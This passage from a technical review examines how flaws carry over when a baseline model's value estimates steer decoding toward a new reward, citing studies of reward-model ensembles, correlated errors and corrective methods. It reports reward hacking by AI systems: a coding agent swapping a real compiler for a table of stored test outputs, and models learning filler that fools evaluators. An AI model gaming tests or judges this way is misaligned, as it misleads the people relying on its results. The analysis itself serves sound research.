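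A robotics experiment is closer to the case of inherited flaws, because its errors had a consistent direction. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports results for choosing among 75 candidate actions when the modelled dynamics responded too little. Softer selection raised the rate of safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The gain was modest, as expected if softer selection leaves the error in place.

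### Longer search in coding agents

More search might eventually replace a trick with a real solution. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that checked whether the same features worked together, as the written specification required. The paper measures reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates.

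An outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code and chose which version to build on. The visible pass rate came close to 100% in most settings, but the typical gap persisted throughout the search, and the largest gaps often grew. Claude Code's gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies.

In one run, the search discarded a genuine C compiler in favor of a table of stored outputs because the table scored higher. The agent, Codex, had written a 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test program to its stored output. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

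Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together, which may reflect the difficulty of the task more than exploitation of the tests. The gap therefore includes failures that may not be hacking. Adding visible tests of combined features reduced the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9 but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler.

The visible tests in SpecBench resemble a biased critic in that they have the same gaps every time the search uses them, although SpecBench involved no borrowed value estimates. Further search can't reveal a fault that the tests never check for, and it creates more opportunities to exploit the gaps.

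### Errors that averaging does not remove

Random errors are fairly harmless by comparison. Wang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reward while steering with ARGS, then scored the results without the noise. The average reward fell from 3.23 to 3.14 in one setting and rose from 3.26 to 3.31 in another. They used moderate steering strength, so the finding may not hold for strong steering.

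Reducing the noise in value estimates can make an inherited error determine the choice more often. Suppose the baseline has learned to write slightly better advice after an opening compliment, while the steered model would do equally well after any opening. Estimates from the baseline's continuations then overrate complimentary openings by 0.1. One of ten candidates begins a compliment, and the score of a single continuation has a standard deviation of 0.3. The table shows how often the compliment has the highest average score if the errors are normally distributed.

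| Continuations per candidate | Compliment ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 100 | 94% |

Without the bias, the figure would be 10% in every row. More continuations reduce the noise but not the bias. The extra computation that makes Transfer Q* more reliable in direct transfer can therefore make an inherited preference almost certain to determine the choice in indirect transfer.

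Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a related problem outside language models. They infer a reward from expert behaviour in one environment and use it to plan in another. If they estimate the reward first and then treat it as fixed, its error carries over to the new values in direct proportion. Estimating the reward and the new values together removes this proportional effect, though other estimation errors remain. A simulation of sepsis treatment supported the comparison. The joint method needs data from the original environment, which someone who downloads a finished baseline usually doesn't have, so they must take the baseline's errors as fixed.

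## Flaws that the old and the new reward share

Averaging more continuations cannot remove a systematic error, and changing the reward may not either. The housing charity expects r_T to correct what r_B got wrong, but r_T may have the same flaws if both reward models started from the same pretrained language model or learned from the same public collection of comparisons. Even if the charity collects its own comparisons, its raters may read as quickly as the earlier ones did and like compliments just as much. If so, steering makes compliments more common, as in the earlier case where they rose from 60% to 80%.

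Public reward models do seem to share at least one such habit, the taste for agreement with users' mistakes that Shapira and colleagues measured.

### Shared and private error

Suppose n reward models score a response y to some prompt. The score from model i is

r_i(y) = q(y) + c(y) + u_i(y),

where q is the true quality of the response, c is an error that all n models make, and u_i is an error that only model i makes. If the private errors are independent of c and of each other and equally large on average, the error of the average score has variance

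Var(c) + Var(u)/n.

Averaging divides the private part by n and leaves the shared part unchanged. Afrin and Shihab (2026) derive this formula in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* and note that only errors that differ between responses matter.

If the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.3 and each model's private error has a standard deviation of 0.4, a single model's total error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging ten models lowers it to 0.33, and averaging a thousand lowers it only to 0.30.

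Whether the remaining error does harm depends on its size relative to the real difference between two responses. Suppose a careful reply to the tenant is truly 0.3 better than one that opens with a compliment and guesses which country's law applies. The private errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4, as before. The table shows how often the average score ranks the careful reply first.

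| Shared bonus for the compliment | 1 model | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 71% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 43% | 29% | 4% |

Adding models helps as long as the shared bonus is smaller than the true difference, but makes the wrong choice more likely once the bonus is larger.

Borrowing involves two rewards, r_B and r_T. With the baseline as the prior, the steered model pursues approximately r_B/β + r_T/α. Splitting each reward into its parts gives

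(1/β + 1/α)(q + c) + u_B/β + u_T/α.

Steering therefore works like a small ensemble. The shared error grows by the same factor as the true quality, so steering doesn't reduce it relative to the quality. The private errors partly cancel. Their standard deviation relative to the quality falls by 29% if α = β, but by only 9% at α = 1 and β = 0.1, because the old reward dominates the sum. The importance weight doesn't correct c either, because c cancels out of it.

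Afrin and Shihab also bound how much search can inflate scores through the remaining error. If a method picks the highest-scoring of K responses, and the errors have variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the winner's expected overestimate is at most √(2v · ln K), apart from any constant offset for the prompt. With the numbers above, the bound is 1.07 for one reward model and ten responses. For an unlimited ensemble, whose only error is the shared one, the bound reaches 1.07 at about 600 responses. An ensemble therefore allows more search than a single model, but not unlimited search.

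Disagreement between the models measures only their private errors, so comparing their scores cannot reveal the error they share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any function h to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error, which leaves all the scores the same. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether compliments are good or every model overrates them.

Outside evidence of quality is therefore necessary, such as a checkable answer or a careful human reading. A stronger reward model is a poor substitute, because its random errors look exactly like an error that all the tested models share. Afrin and Shihab tried two such models from different families as references. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which have no checkable answers, so on those prompts the models tended to rank responses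 in opposite orders.

### Early work on reward-model ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported an optimistic result in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true standard and used it to label pairs of responses. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. They then trained five much smaller reward models on these labels. The five differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which sets the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data.

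They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When the method chose the best of up to 12,500 responses, true quality never declined with the lowest score or the penalised average, but it did decline with the plain average when the labels were noisy. All three improved the final result by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the penalised average also needed a small penalty for deviating from the starting model, one twentieth of the penalty that a single reward model needed.

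The experiment left out one important source of shared error, biased raters. The labels came from the true standard, with some flipped at random, so they had no systematic bias of the kind that hurried raters who like compliments would introduce. The five models could still share errors from their common pretrained model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully and summarising news without factual errors. Two of the tasks used human preference data. They also varied the pretraining, by training five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task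 and size.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data. But when one of them was used to select responses, models that shared its pretraining seed rated those responses much higher than models with a different seed did. So reward models with the same pretraining tend to overrate the same responses, even when each passes the usual accuracy test.

Ensembles of reward models worked better when the pretraining seeds varied. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, averaging five reward models with different pretraining seeds beat the unaligned model in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% when only the fine-tuning seeds differed and 85.3% for a single reward model. Ensembles helped less with factual summaries, perhaps because every model rewarded writing very little.

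Five hacks survived in every ensemble, including those with different pretraining seeds:

- Helpful answers turned into lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data had this format, whether raters preferred or rejected them, but after training with the ensemble about half did.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- They also copied about twice as long a stretch of the original post.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
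- They also left out numbers, which removes one way of getting a fact wrong.

In the preference data, raters only slightly favored length and copying. Training exaggerated these traits far beyond anything in the data. The reward models had not been trained on such outputs, and they all extrapolated in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this is why the ensemble showed no uncertainty.

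Shared errors also affected their evaluation. One evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, and the other was PaLM 2, a language model that had never seen those preferences. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more reward hacking. Scoring steered text with a reward model related to the target reward may therefore miss some reward hacking.

### Ensembles in 2025 and 2026

The reward models in some later ensembles have even more in common. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trains ten reward models as ten output layers on one frozen Gemma network, which saves memory. Like the synthetic targets in the Transfer Q* experiments, these models can differ only in how they combine the same features.

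In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) analyze a language model aligned with the average of such an ensemble, treating its n reward models as independent draws from one source, such as repeated training runs. They prove that as n grows, the aligned model's true reward approaches that of a model aligned with the source's mean reward, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This result is ideal if the mean equals the true reward, but any error the reward models share stays in the mean, and the language model is optimized for it. Suppose compliments are worthless but the mean reward gives them 0.3. At β = 0.2, alignment multiplies their odds by about 4.5, which raises their rate from 10% to 33% however many reward models there are.

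The theorem doesn't show how large the shared error is in practice, but Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found one large enough to ruin training. They trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it with the probability that an evaluator without access to the right answer would say "Yes" when asked whether the model's answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write filler such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which the evaluator tended to accept.

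They then averaged the judgements of four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. Because they averaged the logarithms of the probabilities, a single evaluator that was nearly certain of an error would have lowered the reward a great deal, so the filler evidently worked on most of them. All four were small models, and one was the model being trained, so stronger evaluators might delay the collapse. Revealing the right answer to the evaluator in 1% of the prompts largely prevented it.

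Disagreement between judges can still be useful if one does more than average their scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with language models scoring its answers against written criteria. On the HealthBench test, the trained model scored 0.296 with a Gemini model as the judge and 0.338 with a DeepSeek model. Averaging the two judges gave 0.307, worse than DeepSeek alone. When the researchers also excluded the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347.

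A refined version that also weighted judges by their confidence brought the best result to 0.364. It needed token probabilities, so it used GPT-4o-mini instead of Gemini. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, so some of the extra gain may come from biases shared by the training and test judges. The 0.347 result doesn't have this problem.

Excluding disagreements cannot remove a preference that both judges share, such as one for longer answers. Liu and colleagues report that answers grew longer after training with any of four judges from three companies. Before training, 4% of responses reached 4,000 characters. Afterwards the share was 16% with the Gemini judge, 43% with GPT-4o-mini, 76% with DeepSeek and 97% with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Much of this text was unnecessary, although a longer medical answer can be a better one. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty shortened answers by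 more than half without lowering their score.

Afrin and Shihab estimate that an ensemble of four reward models reduced the variance of the error about as much as 1.5 independent ones would. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.56 between the models' errors, and at this correlation even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because they measured quality with a learned reward model, whose own errors inflate the apparent correlation.

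In a test with checkable answers, a very small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems. The average of five reward models picked a correct solution for 10% of the problems, and the best single model did so for 7.5%, a difference within the margin of error. At least one of the 32 solutions was correct for about 37% of the problems, so both methods failed on most of the problems that had a correct solution to pick. The five-model average beat a typical single model by 2.8 percentage points, with a range from 0.3 to 5.8.

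### Value biases from pretraining

Reward models share errors partly because they begin as language models. To measure what remains of the original language model, Christian and colleagues had ten leading open-weight reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Four of the reward models were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. The question had 54 versions, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

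The researchers grouped the words using a dictionary that psychologists had built and validated around two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, as it should if the models' preferences are consistent.

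The difference was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is usually considered medium. If the rankings were normally distributed, a ranking drawn from the favouring group would beat one from the other group about 61% of the time. The effect was easier to see among the ten highest-scoring words. For the Gemma-based models, an average of five were communion words and none were agency words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

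The same split appeared in the language models before anyone turned them into reward models. Compared with each other, Gemma gave higher probabilities to communion words and Llama to agency words, in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions. Christian and colleagues also computed an implicit reward by subtracting a Gemma model's log-probabilities from a Llama model's, weighted so that words neither model would use didn't count. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of model sizes, and the gap mostly grew with size.

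Public reward models differ in their training data as well as their base model, so this comparison alone couldn't establish the cause. The researchers therefore trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing well short of closing.

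In further runs, they varied the amount of data from another source between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs. More data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove it. The source of the data made little difference. In two cases the gap stayed open:

- A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 leaned toward communion even more than Gemma's. The lean didn't shrink during training, and after about 100,000 pairs Qwen still differed from both other models.
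- Another group's reward models, built on Gemma and Llama, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write, which may also preserve its values.

This is the most direct evidence that reward models carry something over from pretraining, and the controlled runs make the base model's role hard to dispute. But preferring "love" to "freedom" isn't an error, and one-word answers are very different from advice about a deposit. The researchers cite earlier work in which answers of up to nine tokens showed similar patterns. Nobody has shown how much such a preference changes a full response, or whether it persists in text steered with a borrowed critic.

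The comparison is also limited to detecting values on which Gemma and Llama differ, which follows from the proof by Afrin and Shihab. If both had learned the same preference for confident prose from the same websites, the gap between their reward models would be zero.

### Correlated mistakes across language models

Language models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

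On the larger leaderboard, two models agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 8 points more often if they had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. Models from different companies don't always make independent errors. In one such pair, with no publicly stated connection, the two models gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

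Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of this agreement would arise between any two test-takers, including people. For a borrower, an error that both rewards share has the same effect whether it comes from shared training text or from a misleading question.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models are, adjusting for accuracy so that two models don't count as alike just because both are usually right. They sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared models of similar accuracy from different developers. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The tested models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may have changed since.

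Both groups also found that similarity between models distorts judging, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model's answers correct 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

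These studies measured answers and verdicts, not reward scores, and none involved steering. Their results make it likely that a baseline and a target reward share errors, but don't show how large those errors are.

### When the baseline and the target agree

When both rewards score a response highly, how much the second score adds depends on where the two rewards came from, because that affects how many mistakes they share. Suppose half of all responses are good, and each reward scores 20% of the good responses low and 20% of the bad ones high. One high score raises the chance that a response is good from 50% to 80%. A second high score raises it to 94% if the two rewards err independently, but only to 86% if the second reward repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes. If it repeats all of them, the second score adds nothing.

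Steering makes shared flaws worse because it favors replies that score well. Steering from the baseline toward r_T tends to remove replies that only one reward overrates, so the remaining bad replies are mostly ones that both overrate.

The usual signs that borrowing should work are also most encouraging when the flaws are shared, because they compare r_T only with r_B and not with the true quality. If r_B and r_T both give an extra point for praise and are otherwise accurate, the difference ε between them is zero. The importance weights are then all equal, so every continuation counts fully, and the bound on the baseline's shortfall is as small as it can be.

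The published tests of Transfer Q* have this weakness. The UltraFeedback swap changed the network but kept the same preference data, so the two rewards could differ in their pretraining errors but could still share any bias in the labels. GPT-4's judgments of direct transfer are better evidence than the target reward's own scores. However, half of those setups used Zephyr as the baseline, and GPT-4's judgments aren't independent of Zephyr because its training labels also came from a GPT-4 model.

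### Where variety and more data help

The new reward r_T can still correct flaws that only r_B has, and a borrower has some control over which flaws those are. If a charity builds its reward model on a different base model from the lender's, the two reward models are less likely to have inherited the same leaning from pretraining. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that even a new pretraining seed has some effect, and a different base model, trained on different text, should have more.

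Differences between models can also help when one learns from another. Goel and colleagues trained stronger language models on labels from weaker ones, in 12 pairings across 15 language tasks. The stronger models improved by 7.4 percentage points on average, and they gained more when their mistakes had differed more from the weaker models' mistakes. The accuracy gap between the models accounted for much of this relationship, but a weaker relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the gap. By analogy, a baseline unlike the target may contain information the target lacks. But the same difference makes the baseline's continuations harder to correct by reweighting, so choosing a baseline means trading new information against ease of correction.

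More preference data helps correct errors from pretraining, as the runs with about 100,000 pairs show, because it pulls the reward models toward whatever the raters preferred. During training, Christian and colleagues saw the Gemma-based model raise its scores for agency words and the Llama-based model raise its scores for communion words, so the two moved toward each other. This brings both models closer to true quality if the raters judged carefully, but if they read quickly and liked compliments, more of their comparisons would teach both models that preference more precisely and make the models agree more.

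## Ways to detect and limit inherited flaws

A borrower has to look for inherited flaws in the steered text, because comparing the two rewards' scores can miss a mistake they share. But the borrower can't tell from the text where a flaw came from. If the charity's replies open with compliments, the baseline may have passed on the habit, r_T may reward it, or the reference model may have had it before alignment. Telling these explanations apart takes experiments that change one part of the method at a time.

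### Swapping the baseline

The most direct test for an inherited flaw is to steer toward the same target with two different baselines and count how often the flaw appears with each. In Transfer Q*, swapping the baseline changes both the prior and the continuations used to estimate value. A full test therefore has four arms, one for each combination of prior and source of value estimates.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for a different purpose in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*. They trained one critic on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another on responses from an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, then steered each model with each critic. A safety classifier judged the replies to 200 harmful questions that the test's makers had disguised to get past safety training. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

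| Steered model | No critic | Critic from aligned model | Critic from uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 92.9 | 96.1 | 97.5 |
| Uncensored | 65.3 | 81.0 | 86.2 |

Without steering, the two models differ by 27.6 points. When the same critic steers both, they still differ by 11 to 15 points, roughly half the original gap. Changing the critic matters much less. The critic trained on the uncensored model's responses did better, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because those responses were more varied. A model that nearly always refuses gives a critic few harmful replies to learn from, which creates the kind of blind spot described earlier. With only 200 prompts, the differences between critics may be due to chance, but the differences between steered models are too large to be explained that way.

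Steering here aimed at safety, so the target presumably penalised unsafe replies. A flaw that the target ignores should survive more fully.

Tests of rarer flaws need more prompts. Suppose compliments appear in 10% of replies with one baseline. With 300 replies per baseline, as in the GPT-4 comparisons of Transfer Q*, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the other baseline's rate is at least about 18%. Detecting an increase to 15% as reliably takes about 700 replies per baseline.

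### Comparing with the reference model

Controlled Decoding (Mudgal et al.) steers the reference model with its own value estimates, so it provides a comparison that doesn't use the baseline. If 60% of replies steered with the baseline open with a compliment, compared with 10% of replies steered without it, the baseline is the likely source.

The comparison misses flaws that the reference model already has. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often misleading cues, such as a suggested answer, made a model abandon an answer it knew. The rate was 5.3% for the pretrained model and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning on example responses. That fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference for alignment, so both sides of the comparison would have the flaw and show no difference. Testing the pretrained model as well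 would reveal it.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) is designed to remove such flaws by picking the token whose probability alignment raised by the largest factor. Like the implicit reward, this cancels what the models before and after alignment share, keeps everything alignment added, and requires running both models. It must also exclude tokens that are improbable under the aligned model, or the text typically degenerates.

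The reference arm can also do badly because of the values it uses. *Q♯* (2025) points out that steering with the reference model's average rewards doesn't solve the penalised problem exactly, and can produce a low reward together with a large departure from the reference model. Someone who borrows the baseline's value estimates might then credit the baseline with an improvement that better values for the reference model would also have given.

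### Judges and altered prompts

The steered text needs a judge that is unrelated to either reward, though such a judge may still share their faults. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as biases toward particular models' styles and toward the order of the answers. Showing the judge each pair in both orders deals with the order bias. The style bias is more serious here, because a judge that favours the baseline's style would score the steered text higher for inheriting it.

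One can test a judge for a specific bias by giving it pairs of replies that differ in little besides the feature in question. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) did this in *Alignment Tampering* before using GPT-4.1 to study a model that overused the word "AI". GPT-4.1 preferred the reply without the word in 79.4% of pairs, so the judge's bias was unlikely to explain any increase in the word's use. The charity could do the same by pairing its replies with copies that leave out the compliment.

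Some flaws don't show in a single reply. If the model tells a tenant "you're right", it may be flattering the tenant, or the tenant may be right. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) therefore alter the prompt, for instance by removing the user's opinion or demographic details, then generate new replies and check whether the substance changes.

### One flaw at several steering strengths

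Counting how often a known flaw appears at several steering strengths helps show how it gets into the text. In the log-odds formula for two tokens, the prior sets the starting level and the value estimates set the slope. The table shows how often replies open with a compliment if the prior's rate is 60%.

| Value of a compliment, relative to none | No steering | 1/α = 1 | 1/α = 2 | 1/α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
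| −1 | 60% | 36% | 17% | 3% |
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| +0.3 | 60% | 67% | 73% | 83% |

A constant rate suggests that the habit comes from the prior and has no effect on the value estimates. If the rate rises, either r_T rewards compliments or the baseline writes better advice after them. These explanations can be distinguished by using r_T to score finished replies with and without the compliment. For whole replies, where one choice affects later ones, the pattern is only a rough guide.

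### Planted flaws

The clearest test would be to plant a known flaw in a baseline model, use its value estimates to steer toward another reward, and measure how much of the flaw remains. No published study seems to have done this.

The experiments by Hahm and colleagues come closest. They trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", it wrote a good reply that mentioned "AI" about half the time and otherwise wrote a poorer reply that didn't. They then sampled up to 16 replies per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. They used four public reward models, all of which gave higher scores to replies without "AI" when the content was otherwise similar, but the share of selected replies that contained "AI" still rose with the number of samples.

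The word spread because it came with better replies. One version of the model behaved this way on every prompt. With a reward model trained on that version's replies, the word's frequency rose from 45% with one sample to 97% with 16. With two samples it was 65%, close to the 70% expected if every reply with the word beat every reply without it. The frequency rose from 11% to 33% when the quality advantage was slight, and didn't rise when there was almost no advantage.

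This experiment supports the earlier example, in which steering made a dangerous instruction about rent more common because it accompanied better advice. An unbiased target reward therefore doesn't guarantee that steering will reduce a flaw. However, the flawed model supplied only the candidate replies, so the experiment doesn't test borrowed value estimates. Hahm and colleagues also deliberately built the link between the word and quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training creates such links. Using their model in the four-arm swap would test much of what this experiment leaves out.

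Gaebler and colleagues introduced a flaw into the reward instead, by adding gender bias to preference labels. Ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while a reward built from separate written criteria passed on much less of it. In that approach, a language model scores each reply on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The experiments used 89 of the 329 criteria that the researchers derived from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models.

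Visible weights also make some flaws easy to correct. The weights fitted to preference data rewarded sycophancy, and turning that reward into a penalty made the trained models much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics absent from training. A borrower can repair r_T this way, though it takes dozens of gradings per reply. The repair doesn't change the baseline's prior or continuations, and the grader, which in these experiments was the model being trained, may have its own biases.

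### Potential-based shaping

The remaining corrections concern the borrowed values and the starting model. The oldest of them lets a learner use a flawed critic without any lasting effect on its goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one can add a reward of the form

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to every step without changing which policy is best. Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state, including a borrowed critic. They also proved that other additions can make a worse policy look best, unless one knows more about the task.

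The guarantee holds because the additions sum to the same amount for every reply. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero for finished replies, the intermediate potentials cancel and the sum is −Φ(prompt). For example, the earlier baseline assigns a value of 0.2 to beginning a question and 0.6 to beginning a direct answer. It begins each half the time, so the prompt has a value of 0.4.

| Reply | Shaped reward for the opening | Shaped reward for the rest | Total | Original reward |
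|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful question | −0.2 | +0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Best direct answer | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Shaping lowers both totals by 0.4, so the question remains better by 0.3. The borrowed values only change when the reward arrives.

Steered decoding has no such guarantee because it chooses each token by its immediate effect on the critic's estimate. In the table, it compares −0.2 with +0.2 and favors the direct answer, ignoring the 0.8 that would follow the question. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) shows that choosing by the immediate shaped reward is optimal if the potential is the best achievable value, but may not be otherwise. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that shaping has the same effect on learning as using the potential for the learner's initial value estimates. Further experience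 can correct those estimates, whereas a decoder with a fixed critic keeps using the same ones.

This approach therefore requires a training run on r_T, which borrowing was supposed to avoid. The benefit is that errors in the borrowed critic can slow learning but don't change the training objective. Errors in r_T remain, as do tendencies of the reference model if training penalises departures from it.

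Setting the potential to zero at the end of the reply matters when the potential comes from an implicit reward. Its per-token terms add up to r_B apart from a constant, so adding them to r_T would train the model on r_T + r_B. To prevent this, one has to subtract the same total when the reply ends.

### Looking further ahead

A decoder can rely less on the critic by comparing longer pieces of text. It considers blocks of k tokens, uses the critic only to value the text after each block, and appends the best block. Sun and colleagues prove that if the critic is within ε of the best achievable value everywhere, planning k steps ahead gives

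loss ≤ 2γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ).

As with single tokens, each choice can lose up to 2ε in value, but here γᵏ discounts the loss because the critic's estimate applies k steps later. Adding up the losses over all blocks gives the bound. Strictly, the bound holds only if the method carries out the whole plan before planning again, or if successive plans agree.

The same argument works without a discount if the reply has a fixed length. A reply of T tokens has T/k blocks, and r_T scores the last block directly, so the loss is at most 2ε(T/k − 1). The table uses ε = 0.01.

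| Tokens per block | Bound with γ = 0.995 | Bound for a 200-token reply, no discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Sun and colleagues also show that the poor result for one step can occur, using an example with two rows of states, one with no penalty and one with a penalty of 1 per step. If the critic is wrong by slightly more than 0.5 everywhere, it can rate the penalized row as better. A one-step method then stays in that row forever, and its loss nearly equals the upper bound.

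In the tenant's case, lookahead helps once the block is long enough to contain the whole question. The critic then estimates value from the point after "Where do you live?", so it no longer has to predict whether the baseline would ask it. But the method still has to find a block containing that question. An exact search over ten candidates for each of ten tokens would compare ten billion blocks, so practical methods sample a few. If the baseline begins a question half the time, and 20% of those questions are the useful one, then 10% of its blocks contain it. Ten samples have a 65% chance of including at least one such block, and thirty have a 96% chance.

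Lookahead mainly corrects errors about what comes next, and it doesn't remove a bias toward something already in the text. If a learned critic overrates compliments, every block that contains one scores too high until r_T scores the finished reply. The baseline's own tendencies also remain if it generates the blocks.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea by training policies for simulated control tasks, using a critic learned from an expert's behaviour. On four tasks with continuous movement, one-step training achieved very little, and good results required looking ahead about 20–30% of an episode. The same share of a 200-token reply would be 40 to 60 tokens, but text may not behave like these simulated tasks. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) applies lookahead to text, using a tree search that combines a PPO-trained language model with its own value network. The model and value network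 came from the same run and the same reward, so the paper doesn't test a borrowed critic.

### Retargeting the critic

Another group of methods changes what the critic learns. Chai, Chen and Fan (2025), in *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, study how to reuse data from one task in another, with decisions in health care and business in mind. They split the difference between the two tasks' best achievable values into two parts:

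difference in value = difference in this step's reward + difference in the best expected future value.

They consider the reward difference manageable and the future difference hard to learn or check. Text is an extreme case because all the reward comes at the end, so for every token except the last, the entire difference in value comes from the future. If the old reward gives a question at most 0.4 and the target reward gives the useful question 1, the best achievable values differ by 0.6 once the model has begun a question, even though that step earned nothing under either reward.

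Reusing value estimates from an old task biases learning on a new one. Q-learning trains a critic one step at a time, using the immediate reward plus the current estimate of the best value at the next state. If that estimate comes from the old task, the old reward affects every training target, and more data doesn't remove the error. *One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL* and earlier work by Chai and colleagues replace the old estimate with the current one for the new task and weight each next state by its relative probability in the two tasks. Only the difference in immediate reward then remains, which the method learns from new data and adds back.

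A single reply needs no weights for the next state, because appending a token has the same result under any reward. The difference in immediate reward is also easy to obtain, because r_T can score the lender's stored responses. A developer could then train a critic backward from the end of each response, giving every unfinished text the value of its best next token. Unlike unweighted Transfer Q*, this critic can assign a value of 1 to the start of a question even though the baseline usually continues it poorly.

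Retargeting requires training a critic, and the stored responses must include the useful question at least occasionally. The theorem in the 2026 paper assumes this coverage. It bounds the reward lost during learning by two terms, one that depends on the complexity of the reward difference rather than of the whole task, and one that shrinks as old data accumulate. Like search, retargeting can also overestimate the value of options that are rare in the data. It removes the old reward from the critic but not from the prior, and it doesn't correct errors in r_T.

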